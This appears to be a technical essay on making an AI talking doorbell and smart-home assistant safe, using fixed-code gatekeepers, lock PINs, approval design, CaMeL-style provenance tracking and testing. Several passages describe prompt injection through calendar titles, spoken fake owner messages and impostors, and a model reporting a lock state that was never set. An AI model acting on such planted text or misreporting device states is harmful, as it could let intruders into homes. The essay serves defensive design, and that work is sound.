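Many users eventually stop approving an agent's actions one at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly switched from approving actions to watching them. That can work for programming, where a person can often undo a bad edit, but it works badly for unlocking a front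 door.

The remedy is to ask rarely and to make each request stand out. The AI can control lamps and blinds and make small temperature changes without asking. Google counted fewer unnecessary questions among the improvements to Gemini for Home in April 2026, a change that suits lamps but should not extend to locks.

### Wearing people down

Someone at the door can trigger approval requests on purpose. The closest precedent is an attack on company accounts in which an intruder who already has a password keeps trying to log in, and each attempt sends an approval request to the employee's phone. An attacker got into Uber's systems this way in 2022. According to the company, a contractor refused the first requests but eventually accepted one.

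Microsoft put a number on the risk in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022), where it estimated that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If each later request had the same chance, and the answers were independent, the probability of at least one approval in $n$ requests would be

$$P = 1 - 0.99^n,$$

or about 18% after 20 requests. The true figure could be lower, because a person who gets 20 requests may realise that something is wrong, or higher, because they may do anything to make the phone stop. A doorbell at three in the morning gives people the same reason to press a button.

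Another reason to include a camera picture is that it lets the resident see who caused the request, which an office worker who gets an unexpected login request can't do. The software should also limit the number of requests. After one refusal, it could block further unlock requests from the doorbell for ten minutes while still letting the bell ring. The limit should apply to all requests from the doorbell, whatever name the visitor gives, since an intruder could give a different one each time.

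Microsoft's remedy was number matching, in which the login screen shows a number that the user has to type into their phone. This stops users from approving an attacker's login with an absent-minded tap, because they can't see the number on the attacker's screen. Number matching would help less at a front door, because the number would appear on the doorbell and an impostor could read it out to the resident.

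### When the resident can't answer

One objection to asking a person first is that it removes most of the benefit. A household buys an AI doorbell for the times when the resident is asleep, in a meeting, or unable to reach the phone. If the door can open only after somebody looks at a picture and taps a button, an ordinary video doorbell would do nearly as well.

For expected visitors, the resident can give approval in advance. A plumber due between two and four on Tuesday needs permission for one door and those two hours. The resident can decide this calmly the day before, with much better information than a picture on a small screen. The Google Home app supports something close to this with guest passcodes, which the owner can limit to chosen dates, send to the guest and revoke later. Google warns that a code with no schedule will always work. It would be safer for every guest code to expire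 by default.

Advance approval needs to come with evidence of identity, or it has the same weakness as Bandini's agenda. A code ties the permission to something the visitor has received, and if the lock verifies the code itself, the model has nothing to judge. The plumber can still pass the code to a colleague. The household would often want that, but it may not want a cleaner who has keys to other people's homes to do the same.

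The security company ADT planned a version without codes. CE Pro's *Google to Open Home API for Bespoke Smart Home Automations* reports that ADT's "Trusted Neighbor" feature would use face recognition to give temporary access to people the household had approved beforehand. This would suit a neighbour who feeds the cat and is willing to enrol her face. The risk of the lock opening for the wrong person would again depend on the false match rate and the liveness test, but only during the hours the owner has chosen.

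Unexpected visits are harder to handle, and the most important is from a caregiver who comes because nobody is answering the phone. The household can name a trusted second person, such as a daughter or a neighbour, who gets the request if the resident hasn't replied within a minute. That person needs the same picture and exact wording that the resident received. They should also agree to the role beforehand and know what the resident would want, because it is difficult to judge a stranger at someone else's door from a distance.

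The way the system asks for approval affects security as well as speed. Suppose each of two people has a 1% chance of wrongly approving an intruder. If the system asks both at once and opens the door when either agrees, the chance of letting the intruder in is about 2%. If both must agree, the chance is 0.01%, assuming they judge independently, but a caregiver at the door has to wait for the slower reply. A family might reasonably require one approval by day and two at night, but only one at any hour if a fall sensor has gone off.

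Some residents have no daughter or neighbour who can answer a request to unlock the door. For them, a mechanical key in a locked box works better than any such request, because the caregiver can use it even when every phone in the family is switched off.

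## Fixed rules between the model and the device

A *deterministic check* is a fixed rule in ordinary code or hardware that gives the same answer to the same input and that the model cannot change. It can be as strict as a locked key box, which opens for anyone who has the combination, at any hour and whatever they say. With such a check in front of the lock, the model only proposes an action, and the code carries it out, blocks it or passes it to a person for approval.

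Fixed rules can also reduce how often residents are asked for approval. If visitors should never be able to open the garage, for example, code can refuse every such request without asking a resident.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers used this arrangement for aircraft and other machines well before language models could call tools. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

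Suppose, for example, that a new sorting program is fast but sometimes makes mistakes. Ordinary code can check whether its output is in order and still contains every item. If the output fails this check, the code sorts the list again with a slower method that engineers have proved correct. The final list is right no matter how often the new program is wrong.

A machine can't undo a movement it has already made, so the check has to come before the action. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a system with three parts that does this. A high-performance controller $C_p$ may be complex and has no guarantees. A high-assurance controller $C_a$ keeps the system safe but may reduce performance. A decision module monitors the system's state $x$ and the action $C_p$ proposes, and determines which controller's output $u$ reaches the machine.

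$$u = \begin{cases} C_p(x) & \text{if that action is safe in state } x, \\ C_a(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller has only one manoeuvre, a predefined roll and pull.

Deciding when to switch to the safety controller is harder than building it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) calls this decision the key challenge. Its method calculates the positions the vehicle could reach and switches to the safety controller if they overlap an obstacle or positions that another vehicle could reach.

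The fallback for a front door can be as simple as having the code leave the bolt where it is. A heater that is already running may have to switch off instead, so each device needs its own safe state.

Simplex lets engineers upgrade the complex controller without losing the protection (*S3A*, 2012). An owner can likewise replace the language model and keep the same rules, which is useful because a new model may make different mistakes.

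The protection lasts only while the checking code is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a fault in the operating system can crash the safety controller or the decision module, leaving the machine unprotected. *S3A* describes a version that runs both on a separate chip from the complex controller. The equivalent in a home is a check inside the lock, which still works if the hub crashes or an intruder takes it over.

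### Which devices the model can reach

The simplest rule is to give the model no access to a device. In Home Assistant, the owner chooses which entities to expose to Assist, its voice assistant, which can run on a language model. An entity is one item that Home Assistant can read or control, such as a lock, a switch or a temperature reading. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that choosing which entities to expose prevents voice commands from accidentally controlling locks and garage doors.

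In practice, the hub makes many of these choices for the owner. In the forum thread *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, an owner with more than 6,000 entities complains that Home Assistant automatically exposes every new device's entities. Adding one 48-port network switch exposed 69 ports and interfaces, so a misheard command could have cut off part of the home network. Another user had just removed more than 200 entities that the language model didn't need.

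The list may include locks too. Linwood, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, expected Assist to include no door locks by default, but it had included one of two similar locks. Home Assistant's code always keeps a group called "all_locks" from cloud assistants, but this doesn't block each lock in the group, and Assist can run without the cloud. Defaults can also change between versions, so owners should check the list after adding any device.

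Garage doors are easy to miss on that list because Home Assistant classes them as "covers", along with blinds and awnings. A second label, the device class, marks a cover as a garage door. *Google Assistant configuration*, by Nabu Casa, the company that runs Home Assistant's cloud service, says that Google Assistant requires a PIN for a cover only if its class is "garage" or "door". According to documentation that a user quotes in *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, closing and locking need no PIN.

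A wrong label can therefore remove the protection, just as registering a relay as a "switch" does in Google Home. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* describes a similar case, in which the hub treats a water valve as a switch. Assist then doesn't recognize "open the main valve", because a switch can only turn on or off. The page presents this as an inconvenience, but a rule about opening valves would also not apply to the command that turns on the water. Home Assistant has a tool for changing a switch to the correct type.

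Exposing a lock to the model lets it unlock the door as well as lock it. An owner who wants to allow only locking, the safer command, can hide the lock from the model and expose a short script that locks the door.

### Whether the command is possible

Once the model can control a device, code can check whether the device can carry out the model's command. Hewitt's gatekeeper checks commands against a list of the home's devices, their properties and the values each property can take. The heating, for example, can be on or off, and its temperature can be set from 14 to 35°C in half-degree steps. The front door lock can be "locked" or "unlocked". The gatekeeper does not check free text, such as the name of a song.

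For a home with devices $H$, the gatekeeper accepts a command to set property $a$ of device $d$ to value $v$ only if

$$d \in H, \quad a \in A_d \quad \text{and} \quad v \in V_{d,a},$$

where $A_d$ contains the device's properties and $V_{d,a}$ the permitted values. It checks each setting separately. If the model's reply dims a lamp and sets the heating to 100°C, the lamp dims and the heating stays as it was.

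Hewitt tested the complete system with the same 390 commands she had used to compare models. She used a laptop 40 centimetres from a small voice device to play recordings of people speaking the commands. Some recordings had music, television or household noise in the background. Whisper transcribed each command, a Qwen model produced the settings, and the gatekeeper checked them. LEDs represented the appliances, including locks and heaters. The larger model had to run in a compressed form to fit on the graphics card alongside Whisper.

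| Result | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct settings in the model's own output | 72.1% | 78.5% |
| Correct result after the gatekeeper | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Commands in which the gatekeeper blocked something | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Time from the end of the recording to the result | 1.98 s | 2.71 s |

The gatekeeper seems to have raised the smaller model's accuracy by almost nine percentage points, but part of that gain comes from slightly different scoring. The gatekeeper can delete a wrong setting but can't supply the right one. The second score counts a blocked command as no action, and Hewitt also ran the expected answers through the gatekeeper's rules. Blocking the model's attempt at an impossible request therefore turned an error into a correct result. The second score also ignores settings that would have changed nothing. This is still a reasonable way to measure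 what happens in the home.

With the larger model, about 70 of the 390 commands still had the wrong result after the check, roughly twice as many as the gatekeeper had intercepted. Some of these errors were only failures to act. In the rest, the model issued a command that a device could carry out but the resident hadn't given.

Hewitt's breakdown of 35 blocked commands shows which errors the check catches. In 16, the model gave a value the device didn't have, such as "locked" for a window that could only be open or closed. It invented a property in 12 cases and a whole device in two. In the other five, the value was out of range, such as 95 for the air conditioning.

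Only those last five look physically dangerous, and many real appliances would have rejected them anyway. Blocking the others is still worthwhile because the system keeps its own record of the home, which the model uses for later commands. Without the check, the record would list a window as locked when it was really open.

In Hewitt's system, the gatekeeper checks the settings but not the model's explanation, which goes to the loudspeaker by a separate path. The speaker could therefore announce that the window is locked even though the gatekeeper blocked the command to lock it. It would be safer for fixed code to write the announcement from the state the device reports afterwards.

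The gatekeeper blocked slightly more commands from the larger model, and Hewitt suggests that errors may not decrease as models grow. But the difference was only about six commands, and the larger model also proposed settings more often. Of the commands in which each model proposed any settings, the gatekeeper blocked about 10% and 11%.

To reduce needless refusals, Hewitt suggests letting the gatekeeper correct small mistakes. It could change a value to the nearest permitted one, match a device name that is nearly right, or return the error to the model for another attempt. This would work well for lamps. With a lock, however, matching a nearly right name could open the wrong door, and repeated attempts would give a mistaken or manipulated model more chances to find a command that passes. For consequential actions, the gatekeeper should therefore refuse a faulty command rather than guess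 what was intended.

### Whether the command suits the moment

Hewitt's gatekeeper would still have let Qwen unlock the garage in response to the request to guard the home. Its rules would also allow heating to 35°C in a baby's bedroom. A check on a command's form can't catch either problem, because the danger comes from the situation in the home.

Hewitt proposes adding rules in future that depend on the situation, such as one that stops the system from disabling home security at night. The facts useful for such rules in a home are mostly simple: the time, whether anyone is in, whether the alarm is on, and how many requests have come in recently.

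The following sketch puts the checks in order. Each "refuse" or "ask" ends the process.

```
check(request):
    if request.action not in allowed[request.account]:  refuse
    if not possible(request.device, request.value):     refuse

    if request.action is "unlock front door":
        if alarm is set to "away":                      refuse
        if unlock requests in the past hour > 5:        refuse
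        if no visit is booked for this time:            ask a resident
        unlock, using the code the visitor typed

    if request.action is "turn on heater":
        if nobody is in the room:                       refuse
        turn on for 60 minutes at most

    if request.device is on the harmless list:          carry out
    refuse
```

The final line covers everything the owner forgot. An owner who lists only forbidden actions will allow any dangerous one they didn't think of. The account in the first line must come from the request's login. If the program took it from the model's text, a visitor could try to persuade the model to write "resident".

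A time limit can greatly reduce the effect of a model's mistakes. Suppose five strangers a day come to the door between eight in the morning and eight in the evening, and the model wrongly tries to unlock for 1% of them. Without a rule, that would be about 18 wrong openings a year. If the code allows unlocking only during one booked two-hour visit a week, about 2.4% of the callers come at a time when a mistake could open the door, and the expected number falls to

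$$5 \times 365 \times 0.01 \times \frac{2}{84} \approx 0.43,$$

or roughly one every two years and four months. This assumes that callers arrive evenly through the day. It doesn't apply to an intruder who has seen the plumber's van before and comes during the booked visit, which is why the sketch also requires a code.

Refused requests count toward the request limit as well as granted ones, so a prankster could use it up and leave an expected guest outside. The guest should therefore be able to open the door with a keypad code, without going through the model.

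The model must also be unable to change the facts the rules rely on. If a rule allows unlocking only in "home" mode, for example, a model that can change the mode can switch to "home" and then open the door. It is better for the rule to check the alarm panel if turning off the alarm requires a code.

Sensors can be wrong too, and a fixed rule will act on their errors. Many occupancy sensors detect movement, so they may register a resident asleep under a blanket as absent, and the rule in the sketch would then block the bedroom heating on a cold night. For a frail resident, a heater that is safe to leave running would be better than a rule that depends on movement.

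*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for gateways, the boxes that connect devices to the network. Language models propose combinations of ten security measures, such as blocking an address or separating devices from one another. A fixed program then selects a conflict-free combination that doesn't overload the gateway. In runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, none of the selected combinations contained a conflict.

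That perfect score follows from the design, since the fixed program can't select a combination that its own table marks as conflicting. If $A$ is the set of actions the rules permit at a given moment and $g$ is the fixed program, then

$$g(c) \in A \cup \{\text{no action}\} \quad \text{for every proposal } c.$$

This holds for any proposal, including one from a model that an attacker controls. Training cannot give a language model such a guarantee. But the guarantee does not ensure that $A$ is right. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the program or its list of measures, and in a home the owner must also have written sensible rules.

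### A code that the lock checks

All the rules so far run in one part of the hub, so they protect the door only against requests that pass through that part. If the lock itself requires a secret code, every remote command needs that code, whichever program sends the command.

The Matter standard includes an optional setting that makes a lock reject any remote lock or unlock command without a valid PIN. The lock itself checks the PIN against those stored in its memory, so a model without a PIN can't move the bolt, however many commands it sends.

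The PIN that Home Assistant requires for Google Assistant gives weaker protection, because the hub checks it and the lock never receives it.

The lock's own PIN protects against a mistaken model only if a person enters it each time. A resident can enter it on a phone when approving a request, or a visitor can type it on the lock's keypad. Home Assistant lets owners save a default code for a lock, which the hub adds to any command that lacks one. This is convenient, but the hub also adds the code to the model's commands, so the lock accepts them as if a person had entered the code.

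Visitors shouldn't read their codes aloud to a talking doorbell either. The code would then be in the transcript, which goes to the speech recognition service and the language model, and a later visitor might persuade the model to repeat it.

Giving every guest a separate code makes it easier to cancel one, but also makes guessing easier. If a lock accepts 20 four-digit codes, a random guess has a 0.2% chance of matching one, and three guesses have about a 0.6% chance. With six-digit codes, three guesses have a 0.006% chance. Old codes should therefore expire, even if the owner trusts everyone who has one.

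The lock also has to enforce its rule correctly, which Nuki's lock didn't always do before the 2022 patches. An owner can test for the simplest such failure by sending an unlock command from the hub without a PIN and checking that the bolt doesn't move.

### Keeping outside text away from commands

The text of a calendar invitation can cause a window to open only if the assistant's software lets it influence device commands. Filters look for harmful text before it reaches the model. A programmer can instead design the software so that such text cannot influence a command, however it is worded.

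*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several companies and universities, starts from the principle that once a model has read text from an outsider, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six ways to do this and illustrates them with examples, but does not measure how many tasks each design can complete.

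In one of these designs, the model writes its plan before it reads any outside text. If a resident asks about the day's appointments, the plan has two steps: read the calendar and report the result. A malicious event title can change what the resident hears, but it can't add a third step that opens a window.

Outside text from earlier in the conversation must not influence the plan either. In the attack by Nassi and colleagues, the window opened only after the user thanked Gemini. If the assistant wrote a new plan at that point, with the old event title still in its context, the title could lead it to include opening the window. Fixing the plan separately for each reply would therefore not have been enough to stop the attack.

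A second design uses separate models for reading and acting. The reading model receives the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary code accepts only a value of a fixed type from it, such as a time or one of the words "courier", "tradesman" and "other". The acting model never receives the original text. If only those three words are permitted, an attacker can at most make the reading model return the wrong one. The name extraction in RinGPT 2.0 is a weaker version of this design, because a name can be any string of words.

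Control over the data a plan uses may still be enough to do harm. Suppose a resident says, "Unlock the door that the cleaner's email mentions." The plan is to read the email, find the door and unlock it. If someone other than the cleaner wrote the email and named the garage, the plan runs as intended and unlocks the garage.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tracks where each value came from. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from outside text. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its sources. When the program combines two values, the result's label lists the sources of both.

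$$\text{sources}\big(f(a, b)\big) = \text{sources}(a) \cup \text{sources}(b)$$

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. A rule for the front door might require the choice of door to come only from the resident. In the example, the label on "garage" includes the email, so the software refuses the call or asks the resident.

The labels have to cover conditions as well as values. If the program unlocks the door whenever the reading model returns "courier", the owner supplies the door's name, but the visitor's words determine whether it opens. A rule that checked only the name would miss the visitor's influence.

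On AgentDojo, a set of tasks involving email, banking, travel and office messages, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place. The same kind of system without the defence completed 84%, so the defence reduced the number of completed tasks by about one twelfth. That is a small loss to accept for a safer lock or heater, though none of these tasks took place in a home, and the loss depends on how strict the rules are. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the rules, and that too many approval requests could tire users.

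If a talking doorbell has a rule against acting on information from outside sources, the model can never open the door to an unexpected visitor. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian criticise this kind of isolation in general because it blocks actions even when the outsider's claim is true. For a door, blocking the action is often the right result, since a resident can still open it and an expected guest can use a code.

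Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, also from 2025, offers a quicker test for people who don't want to build anything like CaMeL. Under the rule, an AI agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside.

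Whether a talking doorbell needs human supervision under the rule depends on how one reads the second property. The doorbell already has the other two, because it takes in untrustworthy speech from visitors and can open a door. If the lock counts as a sensitive system, the doorbell has all three properties and a person has to supervise it. If only private data counts, the owner could satisfy the rule by deleting the list of appointments, and a stranger could still get it to open the door. The first reading is therefore the only useful one in a home.

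### Lost flexibility, old rules and side doors

Fixed rules take away some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. If a plumber's appointment moves from two o'clock to one, a model might let him in after he explains the change, but a rule set for two o'clock would still keep the door locked.

However, the owner can choose a different balance for each device. Blocking one legitimate request in 20 would be annoying for lamps but acceptable for a door with a keypad. Rules can also send unusual cases to a resident instead of refusing them, so the plumber who arrives early waits a minute for an answer. The model is still useful here, to interpret what he said and pass it on to the resident.

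A more serious objection is that owners may neglect the rules. Hewitt's rules need an entry for every device, and she expects the work of maintaining them to grow with the size of the home. If the owner adds a lamp and forgets to update the list, the gatekeeper rejects commands for that lamp, and somebody soon notices. With Home Assistant's automatic exposure, an owner who forgets to check the list may leave a new device open to the model and never notice. A system that refuses new devices by default is therefore the better choice for a household that won't maintain its rules carefully.

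Outdated permissions are harder to notice than missing ones. A rule that lets the cleaner in on Tuesdays will keep working after she has stopped coming, and nobody will complain. Permissions should therefore expire after a few months unless the owner renews them, while prohibitions can stay indefinitely. Keeping the list short also helps. In a typical home, only the locks, the garage door, the alarm and a few heating or cooking appliances need rules that depend on the situation.

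The biggest weakness is often another way to give the same command that bypasses the rule. IFTTT's scene for unlocking a door is one example. Home Assistant's scripts and scenes, which are saved sets of actions, are another, because Nabu Casa says Google Assistant can start both but doesn't list them among the secure devices that need a PIN.

Automations can also bypass the rules. Hewitt showed that Qwen could turn requests such as "stop cleaning after 22:00" into automations, though it made up parts of the format, including a field for a range of times. Her gatekeeper checked only immediate commands, so a model could still write an automation that unlocks the door at midnight, unless the same rules apply when the automation runs.

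Programmers may also bypass a restricted connection because it limits what they can do. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected Home Assistant's interface for language models because it covered only exposed entities and excluded all administrative work. They used the general programming interface instead, with a temporary token that gave their agents access like a privileged user's. An authorised person could revoke the token at any time.

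As precautions, the researchers wrote each of the agent's tools by hand, gave it no access to the operating system or network settings, and connected no critical devices. When they asked the agent for information from restricted areas, it tried the tools it had but failed. In this setup, however, Home Assistant's list of exposed entities no longer protects anything. The protection depends on the tools the programmers wrote, and an owner who copies the method in a home with a smart lock could easily give the agent a tool it should not have.

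The best way for an owner to find routes around a rule is to pick one forbidden action, such as unlocking the back door at night, and try it by voice, through the app, with a script, with a new automation and through the programming interface. If any attempt succeeds, the owner can close that route or turn on the lock's PIN requirement, which covers every route as long as no saved code is sent with the command.

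## The example doorbell redesigned and tested

Bandini's doorbell needs few new parts to follow these rules. The camera, speaker, microphone and ChatGPT can all stay, but ChatGPT's reply no longer controls the door. The model may greet visitors, describe them to a resident, send a notification and turn someone away. It has no unlock tool, and the doorbell's account on the hub has no permission to unlock anything.

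When the model turns someone away, it only ends the conversation, so a guest with a valid code can still get in after a wrong refusal. The board's relay can stay too if the owner connects it to an indoor chime, where a wrong signal only makes a noise.

### Two ways to get in

The door opens for a one-time code or a resident's approval. A plumber's visit on Tuesday from two to four would work like this:

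1. A resident enters the visit in the agenda. An ordinary program picks a random six-digit number and sends it to the plumber.
2. At two o'clock, the hub stores the number on the lock.
3. The plumber types the number on the lock's keypad. The lock finds that it matches, opens, and deletes it.
4. At four o'clock, the hub removes the number if nobody has used it.

Home Assistant can do this with suitable Matter locks. According to Frenck's release notes, *2026.4* (2026), an automation can create a one-time PIN and send it to a guest, and the lock deletes the PIN after one use. Home Assistant's *Set lock user* lists single-use, date-restricted and expiring users as separate types, so without the fourth step, a single-use PIN that the plumber never typed would still work next month.

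Some locks don't support this. An owner wrote in *Matter support in Home Assistant 2026.4*, a post on Nuki's developer forum, that his Nuki Lock Ultra didn't report its PIN features to Home Assistant, so the new lock manager didn't work. Friesen (2026) had trouble with an Aqara U200, and another owner replied that only full-access PINs worked on his. If an owner mistakes a full-access PIN for a single-use one and gives it to the plumber, the plumber can keep using it. The simplest test is to type a new one-time code twice and check that the lock rejects it the second time.

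A visitor without a code needs a resident's approval. The hub sends the resident the camera picture and the visitor's recorded words, and the resident approves by entering the lock's own PIN on the phone.

| Situation | Original doorbell | Redesigned doorbell |
|---|---|---|
| Expected guest with the code | Has no use for a code; opens if ChatGPT matches the spoken name to an appointment | Opens when the guest types the code |
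| Expected guest without the code | Opens in the same way | Notifies a resident, who decides |
| Impostor using a guest's name | Probably opens | Stays locked unless a resident approves |
| Courier | May open, depending on the owner's instructions and ChatGPT's reply | Stays locked and plays the owner's delivery instructions |
| No internet | Stays locked for everyone, and no Telegram message arrives | Opens for a code already on the lock; otherwise plays a recorded message and rings the chime |
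| Fire alarm | Ignores the alarm; escape depends on the lock the owner chose | Leaves the bolt alone; residents use the inside handle, and a fixed rule alerts them and a trusted neighbour |

The original doorbell is more convenient for a guest who has forgotten the code, because the redesign may leave that guest waiting in the rain until a resident answers. But the original makes it just as easy for an impostor to get in.

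The courier's row depends on what the doorbell reveals as well as whether it opens the door. *Autonomous AI Door Intercom (ESP32 + Home Assistant + Gemini)* describes a similar project in which residents mostly enter with a radio tag and Gemini talks to couriers. Its builder says the intercom never confirms to strangers whether anyone is home, but in his own example it tells a courier that the resident is out and asks him to leave the parcel at a neighbour's house. A burglar posing as a courier could learn the same thing. The owner can instead record one message, "Please leave parcels in the green box", which works whether or not anyone is home and doesn't require a model.

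A hub that runs at home can store the plumber's code in the lock even during an internet outage. If the hub is down at two o'clock, the lock doesn't receive the code and the plumber has to ring. Storing the code the evening before would prevent that, but would also give anyone who had stolen it a whole night to use it.

Unlocking the door automatically when a smoke alarm sounds would help firefighters, but a false alarm from burnt toast could leave the house unlocked. A household with someone who can't get out alone might reasonably accept that risk. Either way, people inside must be able to get out without relying on the doorbell. Raspberry Pi Official Magazine describes a relay-controlled magnetic lock that can withstand 180 kilograms of force and warns that it doesn't replace a proper door lock. If a program crashed with that magnet switched on, most people couldn't push the door open,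 so a magnetic lock needs a button inside that cuts its current directly.

Bild describes the ChatGPT step in the original doorbell as optional. In the redesign, the owner can switch ChatGPT off without changing who can get in. The model is still useful for recognizing a mumbled name or relaying what a visitor wants to a resident, but a video doorbell and a keypad lock would do most of the same things.

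### Why two safeguards don't simply multiply

An owner who likes the original might prefer to keep it and have another model review ChatGPT's decisions. Suppose a given attack gets past ChatGPT 5% of the time and past the reviewer 2% of the time. If the two fail independently, the attack gets past both in $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.1\%$ of attempts. But if every trick that fools the reviewer also fools ChatGPT, the figure is 2%, and ChatGPT adds no protection at all. In general,

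$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \leq \min\big(P(A), P(B)\big),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the events that the attack gets past each check. The owner needs to know $P(B \mid A)$, which is how often the reviewer fails on the attacks that have already fooled ChatGPT. Testing the reviewer separately doesn't measure that.

When several parts fail because of one shared source, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, quote definitions from the nuclear industry, the space industry and the functional safety standard IEC 61508. Bandini's doorbell has at least three shared sources of failure.

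- **One microphone.** If a passing lorry drowns out a word, both models receive the same wrong transcript.
- **One model.** If both requests go to ChatGPT, a story that persuades it once will probably persuade it again.
- **One cloud account.** Bandini uses a single OpenAI key for transcription and for the decision, so an unpaid bill or a stolen key affects both.

The key is also poorly stored. According to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the owner writes it into the board's program next to the Wi-Fi password. Unless the owner encrypts the board's memory, a thief who takes the doorbell off the wall can probably read both and use the password to join the hub's network. From there, the thief could exploit flaws in the hub. In March 2026, for example, Home Assistant disclosed a critical flaw that exposed parts of some add-ons to anyone on the local network. Frenck lists the version that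 fixed it. Putting the doorbell on a separate guest network prevents a password stolen from it from giving access to the hub's network.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

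$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten judges at 0.21, that is about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier models they tested, including ones from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more strongly correlated errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

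*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. A household that asked all nine models would have received a unanimous wrong answer to about one question in 20.

None of these judges was guarding a door, but a correlation of 0.21 makes a large difference to the example. With error rates of $a$ and $b$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both checks fail is

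$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)} \approx 0.001 + 0.21 \times 0.0305 \approx 0.74\%,$$

or about seven times the figure for independent checks. Fixed rules differ more from a language model than another language model does, but they can share its inputs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) asks whether the two kinds of check fail independently and recommends testing the whole combination, as its title suggests.

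The redesigned doorbell has a different structure, because the code and the approval are alternatives and an intruder needs only one of them. The risks therefore add up to at most

$$P(\text{entry}) \leq P(\text{code guessed}) + P(\text{wrong approval}).$$

Three guesses at a single six-digit code have a three-in-a-million chance of success. Microsoft estimated that about 1% of people approve a simple login request on the first try. If residents did the same, these approvals would account for almost all the risk. Making requests clearer and less frequent would then reduce the risk noticeably, while a longer code would not.

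### Testing with the lock disconnected

The owner should first run the doorbell for several weeks with an LED in place of the lock or relay. A resident opens the door to real visitors by hand, and the log records what the system would have done. This finds faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a greeting that is too quiet or a microphone that picks up next door's television. With five visitors a day, a month gives about 150 trials.

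The owner can save recordings of some of these visits, with the visitors' permission, and replay them after every change. Feeding a recording directly to the transcription program tests the software. Playing it through a loudspeaker at the door also tests the microphone. The owner should run both tests, because a fault that appears only at the door comes from the microphone or the noise around it.

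The owner should write down the correct decision for each recording before the test begins. Zhang and colleagues did this for PromptShield-Home, where at least five of them had to agree on the decision for every clip. They also filmed pairs of scenes that differed only in the fact that mattered, such as a fall and a yoga pose. A similar pair of visits can expose the flaw in Bandini's original doorbell. Roni Bandini says his name at the door, and then a neighbour says "Roni Bandini". If both get in, the owner doesn't need a larger sample to confirm the flaw.

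Fakes, planted instructions and ordinary mistakes need separate tests and results. A doorbell that handles 190 ordinary visits correctly but fails all ten attacks would still score 95% overall. Wrong actions and missed ones also need separate counts, as in PromptShield-Home.

| Test | Examples | Wrong action | Missed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | A visitor mumbles, gives no name or speaks over traffic | Tells a stranger that nobody is home | Doesn't notify anyone about a caregiver |
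| Fakes | A photograph, a recorded voice, a guest's name | Tells the resident that Anna is outside | Turns the real Anna away |
| Planted instructions | A spoken "message from the owner", a sign, an agenda entry | Sends the resident a false or altered message | Ignores an honest visitor who mentions the owner |

In the redesign, the bolt should never move during these tests. If it moves even once, the model has a route to the lock that the owner missed. To test planted instructions, the owner can start with a fixed list of sentences, but it is better to have an inventive friend spend an afternoon trying new ones, adapting each attempt to the doorbell's last reply.

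Each recording needs several runs because the model's decision can change from one run to the next. All the tests need repeating when the provider updates the model or the owner edits its instructions. If the provider offers a fixed, dated version of the model, the owner should choose it so that updates happen only when there is time to test.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the original doorbell gets through its month of 150 visits without wrongly opening once. If the true rate of wrong openings per visit is $p$ and the visits are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ visits is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

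$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. For the doorbell, $3/150$ is 2%, so a month with no wrong openings is compatible with a long-run rate of one every ten days.

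The owner would need about 30,000 visits with no wrong openings to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At five visits a day, that would take more than 16 years. One wrong opening would raise the requirement to about 47,000 visits.

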